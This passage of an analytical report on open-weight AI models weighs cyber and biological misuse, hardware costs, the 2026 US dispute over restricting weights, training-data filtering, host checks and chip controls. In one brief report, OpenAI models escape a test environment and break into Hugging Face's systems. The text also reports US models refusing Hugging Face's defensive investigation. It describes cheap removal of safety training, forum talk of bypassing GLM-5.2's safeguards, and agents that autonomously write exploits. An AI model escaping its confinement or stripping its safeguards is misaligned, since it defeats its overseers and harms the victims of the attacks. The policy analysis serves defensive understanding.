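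Prices don't deter attackers who use stolen accounts, because the victim pays. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reports a hacking campaign that took more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations. If some of these credentials open cloud or AI accounts, the thieves can run their next attack at the victims' expense.

Even a large campaign would need relatively little computing power. Spending 100 million tokens on each of 400 organisations would take 40 billion tokens. A server with eight B300s running K3 for coding agents can process that many in about ten days, which would cost $6,500 at $27 an hour or $9,600 at $40. Buying the same tokens from Moonshot would cost about $19,000. The campaign's volume would hardly stand out either, since Fireworks alone processes a thousand times as many tokens every day.

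The richest attackers, such as capable intelligence agencies, already have their own experts and can build or steal tools that criminals can't. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. If so, publishing weights adds little for the best-funded states and more for criminal gangs and less capable governments, for most of which a few thousand dollars is an ordinary expense.

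### Misuse so far

Evidence that attackers use open-weight models grew during 2026, though it rarely identifies the model. In June, a GuidePoint Security consultant said hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The discussions showed interest in the model but did not show that hackers had used it in an attack.

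In November, the NCSC described incidents in Britain in which automated agents tried to break into many organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, causing some outages and compromising some systems. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers could do this quickly and at low cost with agent software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is the clearest official statement that open models play a part in real attacks, but it does not show how much attackers relied on them rather than on resold access to other models.

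The NCSC also noted that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used common tools. An attacker who looks for old, unpatched flaws may not need the most capable model, in which case the cost of running K3 would not matter. The attacks had become faster and more persistent because the agents made many cheap attempts.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a more detailed case, which Google's security teams found on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The attacker's software compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, inferred what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit for the old version and launched it, all without human involvement. The software could use several frontier models and several local ones, which run on hardware the attacker controls. The server also held keys for paid access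 to models.

At least one attacker has combined bought access with self-hosting. The case doesn't show whether hardware costs limited this attacker, because a local model can be anything from a small one on a gaming card to a large one on a rented server. It suggests, though, that attackers needn't use a single model for everything. They could use a cheap local model for the routine steps and any requests that a host might notice, and a paid one only for the hardest steps.

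Attack software is often free. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security with AI agents, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker planted malicious files on three servers within 13 minutes. Tools like these can work with different models, and victims mostly see the attacker's traffic rather than the model behind it, so there are probably more attacks using open weights than anyone can document.

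It is even harder to judge how much harm open models have added. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. GLM-5.3 is very unlikely to explain that increase, because Z.ai withheld its weights until at least the end of August.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it.

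Lambert's main reason for calm is that an attack needs more than an exploit. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. That requirement limits the harm, but it has nothing to do with hardware costs, and experienced criminals already know how to lure people to a website.

### Biology needs fewer tokens

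Hacking agents use many tokens because they try something, read the result and try again, often for hundreds of steps. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a few good answers. At Moonshot's prices, 20,000 output tokens from K3 cost 30 cents. Even the MacBook that ran Kimi K2.5 at 1.7 tokens per second could generate 49,000 tokens in an eight-hour night, without a hosting company seeing the questions.

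Attackers may not need a trillion-parameter model. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. At 4 bits each, gpt-oss-120b's 120 billion parameters take 60 GB and fit on one H100, whereas Kimi K2 needed 16 GPUs at the time.

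Newer open models still answer many questions that their American competitors refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

An attacker who gets good answers from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and these are likely to cost far more than the computing. These barriers keep a capable model from turning everyone into a threat, but they existed before anyone published weights, and the price of GPUs adds almost nothing to them. Such a weapon could also do much more harm than most hacking, so it matters if a model helps even a handful of people who already have a laboratory.

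Monitoring is harder in biology than in hacking because an attacker may need to ask only a few questions, which is also why hardware matters less. A hacking agent leaves the company hosting the model with a long record of commands, whereas a few questions about growing a microbe may look like a student's.

### Whether defenders face the same costs

Hugging Face had to investigate an attack on its own systems in July 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken in, one of several incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked outside systems. Hugging Face asked leading US models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

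Investigating a break-in involves working out what the attacker's code does, which can look much like preparing an attack. An open model was useful to Hugging Face because nobody else's safeguards could block this work. Price probably mattered little, because a server that can hold GLM-5.2 rents for about $650 a day, a small sum for a company of that size in an emergency.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. A critic quoted in the same article calls this claim overstated. One success by a technology company with its own AI engineers is weak evidence of what a school or a small clinic could do.

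Defenders pay the same price per token as attackers, but they may have more reason to pay for hardware. The records of a break-in can contain passwords and customers' data, which an organisation may not want to send to a hosting company. Attackers seldom care who sees their victims' data, and they can rent a server for two hours when they choose. A defender who wants an AI model monitoring its systems around the clock must either pay about $237,000 a year for a server or use a hosting company and accept its rules.

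Defenders, however, can get better models earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became public. Software makers also have the source code, and one fix can protect every user. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, so a volunteer who maintains free software doesn't need to rent a server to look for them.

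Defenders have to do more than find flaws, however. Zhang notes that they have to guard against every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. Every organisation that uses the software also has to install the fix, and the attacker whose server Google found was using newly published fixes to work out where to attack.

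## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 set off a public argument in the United States over whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The participants disagreed about competition and safety, but none of them relied on the cost of hardware to keep the models from attackers. Because of that cost, most people need someone else's machines to run the largest models, so governments could try to limit misuse through hosts and suppliers of computing power as well as through developers.

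### From Kimi K3 to an industry letter

US officials had considered restrictions before K3 appeared. PPC Land, retelling an Axios report of 20 July, describes four ideas:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off US access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
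- The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, and K3 had revived the question. One person familiar with the discussions described a slower approach than a ban, using government purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

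The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft shepherded it. The letter had 77 signatories at first, 235 by 2 August and, by Microsoft's count, more than 270 a day later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business.

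The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as NVIDIA. Many other signatories also earn money when people run open models. They include the chip maker AMD, the server makers Dell and Lenovo, and at least eight companies that host K3, including Amazon, Databricks, Fireworks and Together AI.

### What the signatories assume

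The signatories define open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Running K3 requires a server with eight B300s, which costs about $650 a day or more. But nearly all the letter's examples are organisations, such as start-ups, universities and hospitals, and many of those could afford a server for at least a few days. The signatories also expect organisations to save the largest models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. They ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which implies that a free download isn't enough.

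Their argument about competition doesn't require customers to have any hardware, because hosts compete to sell the same model. K3 has 19 hosts on OpenRouter, which supports this point.

Their argument about safety depends more on hardware. They write that open weights let a broad community of researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Anyone can query a hosted copy cheaply, but studying how the weights produce an answer, or training in a new safeguard, usually requires control of the machines. For K3 that means at least one large server, and LMSYS used 64 GPUs to fine-tune it. Fewer groups can therefore do this work on the largest open models than on small ones, though still far more than can study the weights of a closed model.

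### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". A year earlier, he had cited that cost as a reason openness hardly mattered.

Officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei's main objection is that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

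That is true, but attackers can be customers of legitimate US businesses. Most of K3's identifiable hosts are American, so a ban that covered hosting would have closed those services to attackers too. The attackers could still have bought access from Moonshot or a foreign host, or rented a server, on which a long hacking run with V4-Pro costs about $54. Law-abiding small American firms that depend on hosts would have found it harder to replace their access. Amodei's conclusion therefore holds, although he does not account for the hosts.

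Amodei's greater worry is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether anyone can download the weights makes no difference to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He supports three measures instead of a ban:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
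- deterring industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's
- requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

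Much of the remaining disagreement is about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants testing first, because nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them. Waiting is less dangerous with hacking, since software makers can often fix a flaw after the first attacks. With biology, the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic if Amodei is right to fear that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

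Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. A US law could make Meta delay a release, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

### Lambert's case for a time buffer

Nathan Lambert wrote *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) in the days after K3's launch, before Moonshot published the weights. His newsletter, Interconnects AI, later signed the letter. He assumes that attackers will obtain and run open models even if the law forbids it, because governments can't effectively ban digital products, "especially from bad actors".

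Lambert thinks the lag between closed and open models provides the protection. Closed models, whose developers can control access, usually reach a new capability first, which gives society some months to prepare before open models catch up. He estimates that K3 cut this lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. He considers even nine months short, and fears that heavy restrictions would persuade people that they no longer needed to prepare.

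A ban could also leave American defenders worse off. Lambert describes a situation in which the best US models refuse some cybersecurity work while people elsewhere use Chinese open models to probe American systems. He would rather governments build their own ability to test models, independently of companies that profit from exaggerating capabilities or risks.

The buffer helps only if defenders use the time, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. There is no buffer if an open model is the first to reach a dangerous capability, which Lambert agrees would pose serious risks.

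### What a developer can leave out

The choices a developer makes before releasing a model's weights affect every user, including people who run the model on their own machines or in a foreign cloud. In October 2026, Moonshot acted at this stage to limit how well its next model could hack.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The model is the same size as K3, so it should need about the same hardware.

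According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could still use the model to solve about four in five tasks. If the failures were random, a second attempt at each failed task would raise the success rate to 96%. The filtered model probably can't solve some tasks however often it tries, so retrying would help less than that.

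The filtered model also outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. Leaving hacking out of that later training wouldn't remove what K3 had already learned, and better general coding skills probably make a model better at hacking too. So Moonshot made K3.1 Pro less capable than it could have been, but attackers still got a better tool than K3, which they could download in July.

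Moonshot says it aims to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the best closed models set the limit. In July, those models scored more than twice as high as K3 on ExploitBench, so an open model could have doubled K3's score without violating that aim.

Filtering is nevertheless harder to undo than training a model to refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Removing a refusal gives an attacker access to an ability the model already has. If the ability is missing, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data and more computation.

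This is one of the few cases where K3.1 Pro's size gives some protection. LMSYS's 12-hour training run on K3 would cost about $2,600 in rented GPUs, enough to discourage a casual attacker but not an organised criminal group. If the group used low-rank adaptation, it would produce a small file that it could share with anyone else running the model.

Filtering one model also does not affect the others. K3 and GLM-5.3 remain available, and their licences or existing copies make them practically impossible to recall.

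Legitimate users also lose some capability. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether the user means to fix or exploit them, so K3.1 Pro is probably worse at these checks than it might have been. Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

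A week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they would cover Chinese developers, whom an American testing law couldn't reach. They could also stop Chinese companies from releasing models that defenders in other countries use.

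### What a host can check

After a model is released, hosts can still set terms of use, monitor for suspicious requests, verify customers' identities and close accounts. These measures apply to people who can't afford hardware and attackers who don't want to rent a server, but not to anyone who runs a model independently. One country's rules for hosts also don't bind hosts abroad.

Terms of use do little on their own to stop attackers, who will agree to anything. They mainly give the host a clear reason to close an account once it notices a problem.

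A host can't easily detect hacking from the amount a customer uses alone. A hacking run of 100 million tokens uses about as much text as 11 of the coding sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded, and a programmer with a few agents could easily use that much in a week. The host therefore has to examine the requests, and even then an attack may look like paid security testing. Customers with confidential data may not want anyone to read their requests, and some would move to their own servers if they could afford it.

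Identity checks would make it harder for someone who lost an account to return under another name. Checking only large customers would limit the inconvenience, but attackers could avoid the checks because they needn't spend much. A 100-million-token run on K3 costs between $17 and $48, so someone could make 20 to 58 runs a month without reaching a $1,000 threshold for checks. About 22 runs might well be enough for K3 to complete AISI's simulated attack once. A much lower threshold would catch more attackers, but students and hobbyists would also have to hand over identity documents, which hosts would have to keep safe.

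Anthropic's experience suggests that even a motivated company struggles to identify its customers. It bans accounts that use its models for industrial-scale distillation, which threatens its business directly. But PPC Land reports that the operators use many fake accounts, and that Anthropic can often recognise these accounts only after they have collected a large amount of material. Companies that host someone else's open model have less reason to look for misuse, unless the law or their agreement with the developer gives them one.

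Gateways complicate the checks further. When a customer buys K3 through OpenRouter, the gateway takes the payment and the host runs the model. Unless the two companies share information, the host may not know who sent a request, and it can't tell whether someone it has banned is coming back through the gateway. Under Moonshot's licence, companies that only relay requests are exempt from its agreement for large hosts, so Moonshot couldn't use that agreement to make them check identities.

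The White House's abandoned liability proposal would have given American hosts a strong financial reason to be careful. It concerned security breaches rather than crimes by customers, but lawmakers could extend liability to misuse. Hosts would then have to raise prices to cover the risk or stop offering the models. Large companies could run the weights themselves, but small firms and individuals would have to pay more or use a foreign host.

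Gomes argues that restrictions tend to push people towards informal channels and foreign providers when no supervised alternative exists. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Because the survey concerns employees breaking workplace rules, it is weak evidence about attackers and better evidence that ordinary users will find a way around a ban. Gomes mentions monitored cloud services with subsidised access as one supervised alternative, though he prefers controls built into the hardware.

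### What the remote-access rule reaches

Attackers who rent a server to avoid hosts still need a cloud company. The US government tightened its rules for some of these companies on 19 November 2026, but its aim was to slow the training of advanced models, not to catch hackers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Previously, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent the same chip in a third country.

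*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. A chip in the H200's class counts for less than 21,000 units, so a data centre can supply these companies with more than 570 such chips before the rule applies. The table compares that number with some uses of large models. It assumes that a Chinese company rents all the chips in one overseas data centre that has no other customers from the listed countries.

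| Use | GPUs | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking run on one rented server | 8 | No |
| One copy of Kimi K3 on H200s, in NVIDIA's set-up | 32 | No |
| The smallest system Moonshot recommends for K3 | 64 | No |
| DeepSeek's whole service over 24 hours in late February 2025, on average | 1,814 | Yes |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | Yes |

The rule therefore restricts companies that train large models or serve the public, but not attackers. An attacker running one server with eight H200s would use at most 1.4% of the allowance. The rule also doesn't cover attackers based in other countries, or people using Macs or data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies can also use Huawei's chips, and TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on two of its systems.

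To comply, data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This is a kind of identity check that shows where a customer's parent company is based, but not what the customer intends to do. A supplier breaks the rule only if it knows that the chips will serve customers above the threshold. Data centres that already supply that much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

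Some chips carry stricter conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of H200-class chip sales to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities and list the intended remote users in certain countries. The government gets these users' names only for chips sold under these licences.

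The November rule burdens people who have nothing to do with Chinese AI. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the bureau considers these countries likely routes for smuggling. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. A Brazilian hospital that wants its own server for V4-Pro may therefore have to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company can bring the same chips into Brazil and rent them to the hospital. The hospital could still run the model, but it would lose some of the independence that the letter's signatories promise.

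Chinese companies that only want to serve customers could lose access too. The threshold covers whole data centres, including linked ones, so an operator might refuse to serve a small Chinese firm because its other Chinese customers use too much. The rule exempts only commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

Chip controls may encourage Chinese developers to publish more weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive. If the November rule makes it harder for Moonshot to rent chips abroad, the company will depend more on American hosts to run its models. The controls could make Moonshot's current model more widely available and also slow the training of its next one.

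### Controls inside the chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting downloads would deprive poorer countries of one of their few routes to advanced AI. Most countries can't train a large model, but they can adapt one that somebody else has trained. A 2024 study he cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had GPUs available. Gomes proposes moving control from the weights to the hardware that runs them. He has mainly smaller models in mind.

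His main example of hardware control is FlexHEG, a design that adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor to an AI chip. The processor could check that the chip's owner was following agreed rules and report the result without revealing the data. It might confirm, for instance, that a training run had stayed below a certain amount of computation. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

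1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on verified installations, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips confirm regularly that they comply. If one misses a check, its capabilities are reduced, but it doesn't shut down.

These rules would cover large training runs, but they are poorly suited to open-weight models. Gomes criticises the European Union's AI Act for relying on the amount of computation used in training, since removing a model's safeguards takes almost none. His first rule has the same flaw. He also writes that the rules don't restrict how people deploy models, but the second one does. Anyone may already copy K3 or V4-Pro. The rule would either exempt such models or stop their users from running them wherever they like.

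None of the three rules would stop an attacker who rents a server for two hours. Gomes also discusses limits on computation that the hardware can't verify, which could in principle stop such an attacker. But the limit would have to be below the capacity of one server, so it would also affect every university department and small firm that owns one.

Older chips are a larger problem for controlling use than for controlling training. Gomes compares the change to the phasing out of leaded petrol, in which new products met the standard while old ones gradually disappeared. That could work for training, because developers of the best models keep buying new chips. But attackers can use old chips, since 32 H100s can run K3 and eight H200s can run V4-Pro.

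Smuggled chips would add to the uncontrolled supply. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 GPUs, enough to run 200 copies of K3.

The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. Some processors have protected areas that can prove which program is running, but most of these are CPUs rather than GPUs. In one comparison that Gomes cites, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs. Extending the protection to large models depends on a few companies, above all NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which makes them.

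Legitimate self-hosters would lose some of the control they pay for. Gomes allows for offline use by letting chips check a licence locally and renew it from time to time, but the issuer could refuse to renew it. A ministry that bought a server to avoid depending on a foreign company might then depend on a foreign regulator. Gomes proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union and Mercosur, so that rich countries wouldn't make these decisions alone.
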